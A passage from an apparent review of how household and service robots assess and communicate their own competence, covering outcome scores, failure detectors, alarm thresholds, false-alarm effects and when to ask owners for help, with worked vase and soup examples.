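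4. The software converts the ratio UPM/LPM into a score between −1 and 1. In its simplest form, the score is (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM).
5. The score determines a verbal label.

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, used this method with 100 simulated runs per task in an online trial, discussed in a later section. They labelled scores below −0.75 "very bad", those up to −0.25 "bad", up to 0.25 "fair", up to 0.75 "good" and above that "very good".

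Suppose that the home robot gets 100 points for putting a vase on the shelf, loses 300 for breaking it and loses 1 for every second it takes. The owner's threshold is zero. The robot simulates 100 runs:

| Result | Runs | Points per run | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the shelf after 20 seconds | 80 | +80 | 80 × 80 / 100 = 64 to UPM |
| Gives up after 60 seconds, vase unharmed | 5 | −60 | 5 × 60 / 100 = 3 to LPM |
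| Drops and breaks the vase after 20 seconds | 15 | −320 | 15 × 320 / 100 = 48 to LPM |

UPM is 64 and LPM is 51, so the ratio is about 1.25 and the score is 13/115, or 0.11. The robot would report "fair" confidence.

If the object is a plastic cup, a drop loses only the 20 seconds. LPM shrinks to 6, and the score rises to 58/70, or 0.83, which is "very good". In this example, the robot succeeds in 80% of the runs with either the cup or the vase, but the label changes because the method accounts for the size of the loss. The score also depends on the threshold. If the owner is in a hurry and demands at least 50 points, which means getting the cup onto the shelf within 50 seconds, UPM falls to 24 and LPM rises to 16. The same simulated runs then score 0.2, or "fair".

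So the labels do not stand for probabilities. Conlon and colleagues described "fair" to their participants as an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations, but in the vase example the robot exceeds the threshold in 80 runs out of 100 and still gets "fair". A robot can also get "good" when its chances are only even. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* gives an example in which a gain of 25 and a loss of 5 are equally likely. The ratio is 5 and the score is 0.67, which would count as "good". An owner who wants to know how often the vase will survive needs the plain count from the simulation. One version of the method compares only the number of runs on each side of the threshold and ignores the size of the margins. With 80 successes and 20 failures, it gives a ratio of 4 and a score of 0.6.

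### A misprint in the formula

Designers should not copy the formula as Conlon and colleagues printed it in 2022. The score goes back to work by Aitken in 2016, which Israelsen and colleagues describe as a logistic transformation of UPM/LPM. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* gives the full calculation:

score = 2 / (1 + e^(−ln(UPM/LPM))) − 1

This simplifies to the fraction in step 4. LPM averages the threshold minus the result, so it is never negative.

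The 2022 paper averages the results themselves instead of their distances from the threshold. At a threshold of zero, every result below the threshold is negative, so LPM is negative and the ratio can't be positive. The paper then calculates 2 / (1 + e^ratio) − 1, without the logarithm or the minus sign. When the ratio is zero or less, e^ratio is at most 1, so the score can't be negative.

A much clumsier robot might break the vase in 80 runs and put it on the shelf in 20. Its UPM is 16 and its LPM is 256, which gives a score of −0.88, or "very bad". But the printed formula gives a ratio of −16/256 and a score of 0.03, or "fair". Correcting only the sign of LPM wouldn't help, because then no score could be positive.

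The labels "bad" and "very bad" require negative scores, which the printed formula cannot produce, so the mistake may be only in the write-up. But if the trial's software used that formula, no robot reporting its real assessment could have shown either label.

### What the simulation can miss

A score near zero can come from modest gains and losses or from huge ones. A moderately positive score may mean that small gains are likely but a very large loss is possible. An owner with a toddler would want to know about the large loss, whatever label the score has.

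A hundred runs can also miss rare failures. If the robot breaks a vase in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that 100 simulated runs will include no breakages. LPM could then be zero and the score 1, which in this framework means complete confidence. Even after 100 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. More runs reduce this problem, and *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* uses 1,000 or 10,000 in its examples.

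Assigning points to every result is also difficult, since few owners could say how many a robot should lose for breaking a vase. A later version, the generalized outcome assessment, only requires owners to rank the results. Suppose the ranks are 0 for a broken vase, 1 for giving up, 2 for a slow success and 3 for a quick one, and the owner accepts rank 2 or better. A slow success then counts 1 and a quick one 2 on the upper side, while giving up counts 1 and a breakage 2 on the lower side. If 30 runs end in a slow success, 50 in a quick one, 5 in giving up and 15 in a breakage, the upper total is 130, the lower total is 35 and the score is 95/165, or 0.58. This version is easier to set up, but it treats the step from giving up to a breakage as no bigger than the step from a slow success to a quick one.

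### Revising the estimate during the task

An estimate made beforehand goes out of date if somebody leaves toys in the hallway after the robot has set off. Rerunning the simulation every second would catch this, but would waste computing power when nothing has changed. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) rerun the simulation only when the robot observes something that was unlikely according to its predictions.

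During the first simulation, the software stores the probability of each result the robot could observe at each moment. When the robot then makes a real observation, the software adds up the probabilities of all the results that were less likely than the one observed. This sum is the surprise index, and a low value means a big surprise. If the index falls below a threshold, for which Conlon and colleagues used 5%, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its current state and updates its estimate. Suppose that after ten seconds the home robot should see no toys with a probability of 70%, one toy with 24%, two with 4% and three with 2%. If it sees one toy, the index is 6% (4% plus 2%), and it carries on. If it sees two, the index is 2%, and it runs a new simulation.

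The researchers tested the method in a simulated delivery task. A robot crossed a grid of 50 by 50 squares to one of three destinations, past craters that damaged it and dust that disturbed its steering. In one version, the obstacles moved at the tenth step without the robot's knowledge. There, in 100 attempts per condition, a robot that revised its estimates and changed destination when another looked better made significantly more deliveries than one that assessed its chances only at the start. When the obstacles stayed put, the two did equally well. In a second test, the robot's confidence fell when the researchers added obstacles and rose when they removed them, so a robot using the method can also withdraw a warning that no longer applies.

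The test conditions favored the method in two ways. The robot's simulator used the same rules of movement as the test world, so only the map was out of date. The researchers also chose to monitor the number of visible craters and dust zones, which were what made the task hard. A home robot that monitors only the number of toys on the floor would not detect that a wet floor is unexpected.

False triggers are common but do little harm. Even if the predictions are right, roughly one observation in twenty will fall below a 5% threshold, so a task with 50 independent observations will very likely include at least one. The new simulation will give about the same answer as the old one, so the robot doesn't need to tell the owner about it, although the published algorithm reports every reassessment.

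### Failure detectors for learned policies

Many newer robots have no explicit model to run simulations with. Instead, a learned policy, usually a neural network trained on demonstrations, turns camera images directly into movements. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector for such policies, reports that large general-purpose ones succeed at 80–90% of the tasks they trained on but only 30–60% of new ones. These policies don't estimate their own chance of success, so researchers have built separate detectors to monitor them as they run.

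*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen et al., 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a detector that learns only from successful runs. This is practical because robots can fail in countless ways, and collecting examples of failure means breaking things. The most consistent version calculates a score for how much the robot's camera images and joint positions differ from those in successful runs. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds a limit that changes during the task, since reaching for a towel normally looks different from folding it.

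To set the limit, the team splits a collection of successful runs in two. They use the first part to calculate the average score at each moment, and the second to measure how far a successful run typically rises above that average at its worst moment. The designer then sets the limit far enough above the average that 95% of these runs stay below it from start to finish. This method, another use of conformal prediction, should cause false alarms in at most about 5% of successful runs, provided that conditions stay the same.

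Xu and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots that folded towels and wiped up spills. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures the detector catches and the share of successes it doesn't flag, so guessing gives 50%. A detector that caught 57% of failures and raised a false alarm in 5% of successful runs would score 76%. If the robot failed at 10 tasks in 100, this detector would catch about six failures, miss four and raise four or five false alarms. The reported averages use whichever scoring method did best in each setting, so a designer, who has to choose one in advance, should expect somewhat worse results.

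False alarms increased sharply when conditions changed. The researchers gave the robot a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it, or a green towel when it had trained only with white and grey ones. With the limit set under normal conditions, several versions of the detector marked most runs as failures, including nearly all the successful ones in some cases. Xu and colleagues suggest that many of these successes were slow and jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. Setting a new limit for each situation helped, but it required 17 to 20 successful runs in that situation, which an owner is unlikely to provide after buying new towels.

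*SAFE* detects failures from the activity in the policy's last layer, which tends to look similar across different tasks when the policy is failing. The detector is a small network, trained on both successful and failed runs, that turns this activity into a failure score in less than a millisecond. On simulated tasks that the detector had not trained on, the better of two versions had an average ROC-AUC of 78%, compared with 74% for the best alternative. An ROC-AUC of 78% means that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful run 78% of the time. The figure ranged from 73% to 85% across different policies and test environments.

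That measure uses the highest score in the whole run, so an alarm counts as correct even if it comes after the vase has hit the floor. A late alarm is still useful for a robot that picks up socks, because the robot can try again, but for glassware the timing matters as much as the accuracy.

### How early the alarms come

The evidence is mixed on whether these detectors raise the alarm before a failure happens. The best versions of FAIL-Detect raised it, on average, before a successful run would have ended. But in the examples Xu and colleagues show, the alarm comes as the failure happens, such as when a part slips from the gripper or two arms drop a hammer. *SAFE*, which uses hand-marked times for when each failed run went wrong, reports that its detector can raise an alarm early in a run and potentially before the marked time. In its real-robot examples, however, the alarm comes after the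 robot has frozen or the object has slipped.

Several other detectors try to warn earlier, for example by checking whether the robot keeps changing its plan. Many policies plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. If one plan moves the vase to the left of a lamp and the next moves it to the right, the robot may hit the lamp. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that compares overlapping plans. A stalled robot may produce consistent plans to do nothing, so Sentinel also has a vision-language model check the video for progress. Like FAIL-Detect, Sentinel needs only successful runs, plus a description of the task.

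Comparing plans can be slow. When Xu and colleagues tested Sentinel's plan comparison without the video check, it generated 256 possible plans at every step. This took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their own score, and the alarm usually came only after a successful run would have finished. *ActProbe* (2026) avoids this by using only the plan the robot is about to carry out. It measures how much this plan differs from the previous one and how large the planned movements are. The paper reports that it raises alarms before a failure becomes visible, and that its early detection on new tasks is 9 percentage points better than that of the methods it was compared with. In the paper's main example, *SAFE* detects nothing until the failure occurs.

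*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recognises failure in the current camera image and also predicts the result of a planned movement and how risky it would be. This could in principle stop the robot before it lets go of a vase at the edge of a shelf. The team reports a good balance of accuracy and timeliness in simulation and on real robots. The warning still depends on an accurate prediction, and no detector can predict a failure that has no earlier signs, such as one caused by a cat jumping onto the shelf.

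Warning early also matters because stopping isn't always safe. A humanoid needs power to balance, so cutting it makes the robot collapse, perhaps onto somebody. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* describes PRISM, a monitor the institute developed with Siemens in 2026. The researchers simulated rare but critical situations to find the range from which a humanoid can safely return to standing with its arms at its sides. PRISM alerts an operator when the robot may be leaving that range. If the robot is carrying a pan of hot soup, this warning is more useful than one that comes after it has started to fall.

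### Reading the user's reactions

People often notice a mistake before the robot's software does, so a robot could watch them for signs of confusion. Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, tested this in conversation. Forty participants each had six conversations about recipes with Furhat, a robot with a projected face. The researchers deliberately had the robot interrupt them, give too much or too little information, or make irrelevant comments. After each exchange, participants pressed a button to show whether they thought the robot had made a mistake. They reported a mistake in 27% of about 2,600 exchanges.

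The researchers trained several models to predict these button presses from video of the participants' faces. The best reached a ROC-AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance. The same approach reached 0.78 on short clips of people looking obviously confused, so the models could recognise confusion when people showed it.

Most participants apparently didn't react visibly to mistakes. Seventeen human raters watched 20 of the exchanges without sound and classified only 56% of them correctly. They would have reached 70% by answering "no mistake" every time, since only 6 of the 20 contained one. The raters also agreed with one another no more often than chance would predict.

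The result may not carry over to physical tasks. A broken vase gets a stronger reaction than an odd remark about a recipe, and a microphone would pick up more than silent video. An earlier study that Janssens and colleagues cite reached a ROC-AUC of up to 0.66 using people's head and shoulder movements as a robot gave them instructions for building with Lego. Having a button may also have made participants less expressive, and the mistakes had no consequences for them.

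Still, a robot shouldn't treat a calm face as evidence of success. Suppose it fails at 30 jobs in 100, the owner complains about half of the failures, and the robot records the rest of the jobs as successes. Its record will show a success rate of 85% instead of 70%, and later estimates of success based on that record will be too high. Asking "Is the vase where you wanted it?" after some jobs would give a better record than watching the owner's face.

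### When the model of the world is wrong

Every estimate in this section rests on assumptions, and some failures happen because one of them is false. Israelsen and colleagues note that Aitken's calculation of the outcome score assumes a perfectly known model of the task, a correctly understood request and the best possible plan. If the home robot's simulator contains only dry glass, the robot may report a 95% chance of success for a dripping wet vase. Running 10,000 simulations instead of 100 would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate.

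*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* illustrates the problem with the example of a self-driving doughnut truck that has to avoid a motorcycle gang, which it locates using roadside sensors. Its designers have modelled the roads and the gang's usual behaviour, but may not have considered how unusual weather affects the sensors. In a storm, the truck could then calculate a high chance of a safe delivery from wrong readings. According to the paper, competence often drops drastically when a design assumption fails.

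Monitoring catches some of these cases. If the wet vase starts to slide and the gripper has a sensor that detects this, the reading will contradict the simulator's predictions. Rerunning the same simulator won't fix the estimate, because it still models the glass as dry. After such a mismatch, the robot should lower its confidence in its model as well as in its estimate of where it is in the task. FAIL-Detect has the opposite weakness, because it reacts to anything unfamiliar and may raise a false alarm about a harmless green towel.

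The framework includes model validity as a separate factor, based on how well predicted measurements match real ones. But *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* concentrates on the outcome score and the quality of the planning method, which it describes as the easiest factors to quantify. A designer can roughly estimate the risk from the robot's record. Suppose one job in ten violates the simulator's assumptions, and the robot succeeds in 20% of those jobs and 95% of the others. Its overall chance of success is then 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20%, or 87.5%. The robot should give this figure if it can't tell which kind of job it is facing.

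This correction needs a history of comparable jobs, which a robot doesn't have on its first day in a new home. The robot can still tell the owner what its estimate assumes, for instance that the glass vase is dry, which the owner can check by touching it.

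## Deciding whether a warning is worth the interruption

A robot needs more than an estimate of the chance of failure to decide whether to warn its owner. If it reported every small risk, it would interrupt its owner whenever it might drop a sock. A designer can follow the 2022 checklist's advice against unnecessary information by weighing the disruption a warning would cause against the harm it could prevent.

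### A threshold for warning

A warning is worthwhile if the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than the cost of the interruption:

chance of failure × loss × preventable share > cost of interrupting

The preventable share is the part of the loss that the owner can avoid if warned. Suppose a vase is worth €50, and a warned owner would put it on the shelf by hand. This prevents 80% of the loss on average, because the owner might drop it too. The owner would pay €2 to avoid an interruption. If the robot would otherwise drop the vase, a warning saves €40 on average, so the robot should warn when the chance of a drop is above 2/40, or 5%. For a plastic cup that costs €1, a warning could save at most 80 cents, which is less than €2, so the robot should stay silent even if it is sure to drop the cup.

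Teinemaa, Tax and colleagues (2018), in *Alarm-Based Prescriptive Process Monitoring*, give a fuller version of this rule for business processes such as collecting taxes, with a separate cost for false alarms. A bank that blocks a legitimate credit card, for example, may lose the customer. If the vase's owner hurries in from the garden and finds nothing wrong, that might cost an extra €1. The robot should then warn if p × 40 is greater than 2 + (1 − p) × 1, where p is the chance of failure. This raises the threshold from 5% to about 7%.

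In their model, the preventable share can also change over time. Before the robot picks up the vase, the owner can prevent 80% of the loss. Once the vase is sliding out of the gripper, an owner across the room might prevent only 10%. The threshold is then 2/(50 × 0.1), or 40%, so an early warning is worth giving at a much lower probability than a late one.

Many robots lack the calibrated probabilities that the rule seems to need. Teinemaa and colleagues instead try different thresholds on past cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost. This works as long as the software ranks risky cases above safe ones, even if its percentages are wrong. On records of loan applications, traffic fines and unemployment benefits, the tuned threshold had a lower total cost in almost every setting than never raising an alarm, always raising one, or raising one when the estimated risk passed 50%. A robot's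 designer could do the same with a log of past jobs, if the log includes enough failures.

The model's assumption that somebody acts on every alarm doesn't suit a home. If the owner ignores half of the robot's warnings, the preventable share falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the threshold doubles to 10%.

### What an interruption costs

The €2 is a guess, and a designer can't replace it just by timing interruptions, because an interruption can annoy people even when it barely affects their task. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023), 30 people memorised ten words while walking to a workstation. On the way, a robot asked where they were going so that it could bring the right pen. Over 450 trials with a question, people remembered only slightly fewer words than they did without one, but they rated the robot as significantly less helpful.

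Two details of the experiment may have exaggerated the annoyance. The trial without a question always came first, so people may have been more tired by the time the robot asked one. A hidden operator also had the robot bring the right pen whatever people answered, so the questions never visibly improved the result. People might be less bothered by a warning that prevents damage, such as a broken vase.

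The cost of interrupting also depends on how recently the robot last spoke. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that asks about a person's goal only when its uncertainty exceeds this cost, which is high just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. For the vase, the cost might jump to €6 after a warning and return to €2 over the next hour, so the threshold would rise to 15% and fall back to 5%.

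Another option is to let the user interrupt the robot. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (Terashima, Yano and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot waiter with a button that customers press to signal only that something has gone wrong. A language model then works out the mistake and makes a new plan. The robot delivered the right items in 43 of 50 trials (86%) with the button and 21 of 38 (55%) without it.

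The button can't account for all of that improvement. Only eight of the 43 successes were recoveries after somebody pressed it, so 35 of the 50 trials (70%) would have succeeded anyway. The two conditions had different participants, and the rest of the gap may be chance. Still, recovering eight orders is a good result for a robot that interrupted nobody. The approach suits mistakes that people can see and undo, such as fetching the wrong drink. It would do little to help if the robot broke a vase, and Terashima and colleagues note that their participants were watching the robot closely, which people at home often won't do.

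### Why most warnings can be wrong

Suppose that 5% of a robot's tasks fail, and that its detector catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the successes. Over 1,000 tasks, this gives:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task would fail | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Task would succeed | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 warnings, or 32%, are correct, even though the detector's balanced accuracy of 90% is much better than the 75% or so that FAIL-Detect reached. False alarms outnumber correct warnings because the robot succeeds 19 times as often as it fails, which gives the detector many more successes to flag by mistake. If 30% of the tasks failed, 79% of the same detector's warnings would be correct. So as a robot becomes more reliable, a larger share of its warnings will be false unless its detector improves too.

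Warnings that are mostly wrong can still be worth giving. If every task involved a €50 vase, the 45 correct warnings would prevent losses of €1,800 and the 140 interruptions would cost €280, leaving the owner €1,520 better off. If the robot warned before every task instead, it would prevent €2,000 of losses, but the interruptions would also cost €2,000, so the owner would gain nothing.

### How people respond after false alarms

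Those sums assume that the owner keeps listening. Researchers call the loss of response after repeated false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, measured it in a simulated chemical plant control room. In their first experiment, 56 students did mental arithmetic while an alarm system checked containers for faults. When the alarm went off, they could send the container for repair or let it pass. The share of correct alarms was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group, and the researchers told each group its figure after a practice round.

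By the second half of the experiment, people responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were correct, and to nearly all alarms when 70% or 90% were correct. The response rate rose most between 50% and 70% correct. Of the 35 people whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms.

Participants who ignored the alarms weren't necessarily careless. They lost two points for a wrong response, whether they repaired a good container or passed a bad one. When both errors carry the same penalty, ignoring alarms that are usually false earns the most points. It also gave participants more time for the arithmetic. A vase's owner has a better reason to respond, because a broken vase is much worse than an unnecessary trip to the shelf.

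But people don't decide whether to respond to a warning by calculation alone. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bliss and colleagues in which most participants' response rates roughly matched the share of alarms that were true. If the vase's owner did this and acted on a third of the warnings, the prevented losses would fall from €1,800 to €600. Subtracting the cost of the interruptions would leave a benefit of €320 instead of €1,520.

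In a second experiment with 80 students, people could check whether an alarm was real before responding. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do the arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of the alarms were correct, people checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. The pattern was much the same when Manzey and colleagues lengthened the check to about 14 seconds, but in a fourth experiment it changed when people had more work to do.

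For a home robot, this suggests pairing a warning with an easy check, such as sending a camera image of its grip to the owner's phone. But checking interferes with other work. In the groups whose alarms were mostly false or right half the time, people completed about 61 arithmetic tasks when they could check and 75 when they couldn't.

Evidence from outside the control room is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes an experiment in which people ignored road-hazard warning sounds whether or not they were reliable. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about as often when false-alarm rates differed. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a paper on flood warnings, calls the cry-wolf effect "still debatable". One experiment it reviews found no evidence that fewer false alarms would significantly increase compliance with weather warnings,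 and a survey found no significant link between an area's actual false-alarm rate and how people responded.

Weather warnings differ from a robot's in ways that could explain this. They are infrequent, the danger is often serious, and people can check them by looking outside. A robot that gives 95 false alarms in 1,000 household tasks creates conditions more like those in a control room, where people hear many alarms and soon learn how often they are wrong. It is not known how much false alarms would reduce people's response at home, but a designer shouldn't assume they would have no effect.

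### Graded alarms

An alarm that sounds the same whether a failure is 10% or 90% likely leaves out information the owner could use. A graded alarm has several levels, such as a yellow light for a possible failure and a red one for a probable failure. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared three designs with 44 students in the same simulated plant in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty, and each system gave 68 alerts.

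| System | Alert | Share correct | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three-stage | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four-stage | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

(The first stage in each system is a green light, which means that no alert has gone off.)

With the graded systems, people acted on every red alert and made fewer wrong decisions overall, because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. They missed about as many faulty containers as before, because many of the real faults came with a yellow light. In the three-stage system, about 15 of the 52 yellow alerts were correct, roughly as many as the red ones, and people ignored most of them. That is reasonable if missing a fault is as bad as making an unnecessary repair. For the vase, a yellow light that is right 29% of the time is far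 above the 5% threshold, so an owner who learned to ignore yellow would lose the vase too often.

A four-stage system may help because people treat it like a plain alarm with a stricter threshold, rather than because of its extra levels. People mostly acted on red and amber and treated yellow like green. *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) tested this explanation directly. A plain alarm with a strict threshold improved people's ability to tell real problems from false ones, as did the four-stage system. The strict alarm also led to the fewest misses, even though it stays silent about more real problems, presumably because people took it seriously when it went off.

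In the vase example, the same detector with a stricter threshold might catch 70% of failures and flag 2% of successes. It would give 35 correct warnings and 19 false ones, so 65% would be right. If the owner acted on every warning, the stricter setting would be worth €1,292, less than the €1,520 for the more sensitive one. But if the owner acted on nine in ten warnings from the stricter setting and only a third from the sensitive one, the stricter setting would be worth €1,152 and the sensitive one €320. For ordinary breakages, I would therefore start with one spoken warning, set fairly strictly, and add a silent yellow light only if owners turn out to use it.

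### Rare but severe errors

Some errors are harmful enough to deserve a warning even though they will almost never happen. Suppose the robot is carrying a pan of boiling soup through a room where a toddler is playing. The chance of scalding the child is 1 in 1,000, and the parents would consider it as bad as losing €100,000. If a warning lets them prevent 80% of that loss, it is worth €80 on average, or 40 times the €2 cost of the interruption. The warning would be worth giving whenever the chance of scalding was above 1 in 40,000.

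Simulations can easily miss rare failures, so it makes more sense for the designer to list dangerous combinations in advance, such as hot liquid near a child, and have the robot warn the user whenever it detects one.

Volcano warnings involve a similar choice. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* reports that repeated false alarms can make people less willing to act, but that missed eruptions do severe and lasting damage to trust. People later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean to be justified, although the feared eruption never came. The failure to warn people before Nevado del Ruiz erupted in Colombia drew lasting criticism. The paper suggests presenting an alert as a sign of raised risk instead of a prediction. Likewise, if the robot tells the parents that soup near a child is dangerous, the warning can still be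 correct even if the trip is uneventful.

Even so, parents who hear this warning every evening will probably stop listening. And if the robot uses the same urgent voice to warn them about socks, they can't tell which warnings matter. The robot can often reduce the risk itself instead, for example by waiting until the child has left the room.

In *See Something, Say Something*, Oza, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that patrols a building for hazards and grades its messages by how serious the situation is. It aims to minimise the expected harm plus a penalty for tiring people with alerts. If it finds a knife in a kitchen, it makes a calm inquiry, but if the knife is in a corridor, it sounds the alarm and contacts people elsewhere. In more than 60 runs, it identified hazards correctly 80% of the time, compared with 70% for a version that reacted only to the type of object. Oza and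 colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy comparison and that a simple rule based on location would have been a fairer one.

The robot reports hazards it sees, not its own likely errors, but the same grading could apply to both. The system took about 12 seconds on average to produce a message, which may be fast enough for a knife on the floor but is too slow for a pan that has started to tip.

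### When to ask for help

A question interrupts the owner just as a warning does. A robot using KnowNo asks for help whenever more than one action remains plausible, regardless of what a mistake would cost. With GPT-3.5, its help rate was 86%. At that rate, 100 requests would lead to 86 questions, which would cost the owner €172 at €2 each. Preventing 25 wrong actions would justify that cost only if the average mistake cost more than about €7, which is likely for mistakes with glassware but not with socks.

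Pathak and Krishna (2026) include these costs in the decision in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*. They consider a robot that has just failed, for instance because an object slipped from its gripper. The robot can act on its own diagnosis, perhaps by squeezing harder, or ask a person what went wrong. They measure costs with one retry as the unit. A correct repair counts as 1, a wrong repair adds 10, and a question counts as 3. The person names the right cause 80% of the time, names a wrong cause 5% of the time and gives an unhelpful answer 15% of the time.

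If p is the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are:

acting = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

asking = 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

The third term in the second line covers cases where the answer is unhelpful and the robot uses its own diagnosis. Acting and asking have equal expected costs when p is about 0.59. For a robot that is right 40% of the time, the expected cost is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80%, the expected cost is 3.0 if it acts and 4.8 if it asks, so it should act.

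This is the warning rule in another form. The formulas imply that the robot should ask when (1 − p) × 10 × 0.85 is greater than 3.5, where 1 − p is the chance of a wrong diagnosis, 10 is the loss, and 0.85 is the share of cases in which the person gives a definite answer. The 3.5 is the penalty for asking, which is 3, plus 0.5 for the risk that the answer is wrong. If the penalty is 1, the robot should ask unless it is at least 82% sure of its diagnosis. If the penalty is 6, it should ask only when it is less than 24% sure, and if the penalty is 10, it should never ask.

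To apply the formula, a designer needs to know how often the robot's diagnosis is right, which depends heavily on the sensor it uses. Pathak and Krishna simulated thousands of failures with known causes. When an object slipped from the gripper, the cause was a weak grip, a heavy object or a slippery surface. A small classifier, a program trained to sort failures by cause, identified the right one with an accuracy of 0.99 from force and gripper measurements. The best classifier using camera images reached only 0.55. But when the robot couldn't find an object, images were enough for an accuracy of 0.91.

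Part of the contrast comes from the simulator, which doesn't draw grip force, weight or friction. A real camera might show an arm sagging under a heavy pan. The robot should still check its own sensors before it interrupts anyone. If reading them carries a penalty of 0.5, as in the study, a robot with the 0.99 classifier would expect a total penalty of about 1.6, far lower than the penalty for asking.

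Pathak and Krishna then tested six open vision-language models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. From images alone, none diagnosed the slips better than a program that always named the most common cause. The models' stated confidence was largely uninformative. Qwen2.5-VL gave 50 out of 100 for every slip, and Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100, even when it answered that nobody could determine the cause. When the force data was added as ten lines of text, four of the six did better than that program, but their accuracy was still only 46% to 54%.

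The models also did not account for the penalty for asking a question. At their accuracy of about 32%, they should have asked when the penalty was 1 or 3 and acted without asking when it was 6 or 10. Qwen always asked, whatever the penalty, while Llama 3.2 asked in only 19–29% of cases, even when the penalty was low. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should measure a robot's accuracy by staging failures before it goes into service, and use that figure in the formula instead of the model's confidence.

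Asking helped the four models for which the study reports this result. When they asked, they chose the right cause 70–81% of the time, about as often as the simulated person did. But the scripted answers used the same words as the model's list of possible causes. When the script instead gave replies like "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", Qwen's accuracy fell from 79% to 54%, and Cosmos3-Nano's from 77% to 48%. Real owners are more likely to talk like this, so a question may be worth much less at home than the formula assumes.

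The tests used only 35 or 36 failures of each type, and larger models may diagnose them better. The penalties were also invented, as in the vase example. A designer can use the formula without exact penalties by checking whether the decision changes over a plausible range. For example, a robot that is right 90% of the time should act whether the penalty for asking is 1 or 10. If it is right only half the time, the designer needs a better estimate of how much the owner minds being asked.

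## When and how to announce a limit

If a limit is worth mentioning, the robot has to choose when and how to mention it. The home robot could tell its owner that the shelf is too high when it gets the request, when it arrives at the shelf, or after it fails to put the vase there. It could use speech, a screen, a light, a sound or a gesture. Researchers have tested several of these options, but they usually changed the content of the message along with its timing, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

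### Warning people at the start

Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues (2025), in *What Can You Say to a Robot?*, compared early and late announcements in a mock restaurant. The waiter was ARI, a 1.6-metre humanoid robot that seated guests and took their orders by voice, without a hidden operator. The researchers recruited 120 people and analysed the data of 113. Each person visited the restaurant three times and met one of three versions of the robot:

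- The baseline robot apologised when it noticed a misunderstanding, then repeated its question.
- The reactive robot also explained what it had understood and what it had expected to hear.
- The proactive robot began by explaining that it would seat the guests and take their order, that it might have trouble understanding them, and that they should then repeat what they had said.

These are the average ratings after the first visit:

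| Robot | Enjoyment (1–5) | Ease of use (1–5) | Willingness to use again (1–5) | Trust in performance (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.34 | 3.74 | 3.48 | 4.59 |
| Reactive | 3.49 | 3.88 | 3.69 | 4.74 |
| Proactive | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.00 | 4.83 |

The proactive robot scored significantly higher than the baseline on enjoyment and willingness to use it again, but not on ease of use or trust. The reactive robot did not differ significantly from either of the others.

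The preprint calls the gain in willingness significant at the 5% level with an F value of 1.48, but with groups of this size F has to be about 4 to reach that level. (F compares the difference between groups with the variation inside them.) The means and standard deviations in the paper imply an F of about 5.3, so the difference probably holds. All four printed F values are close to what the same calculation gives for the proactive robot against the *reactive* one, which suggests that they come from the wrong comparison. An F of 5.3 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.024, just under the 0.025 required by the paper's correction for multiple tests. The gain in enjoyment is much more secure than the gain in willingness.

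The early announcement also changed how guests behaved. On the first visit, guests of the proactive robot used 4.6 words per utterance, compared with 3.9 for the baseline. A random sample of ten visits per version contained eight instances of baseline guests starting to talk before the robot was listening, and none with the proactive robot. In the lowest-rated visits, guests of the proactive robot repeated themselves if it didn't hear them, often with visible frustration, while baseline guests tended to wait, apparently unsure what had gone wrong.

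The advice may have contributed as much to this difference as the warning did. The proactive robot told people what to do if it misunderstood them, and also what it could do. A robot that only warned people about its poor hearing might not have had the same effect.

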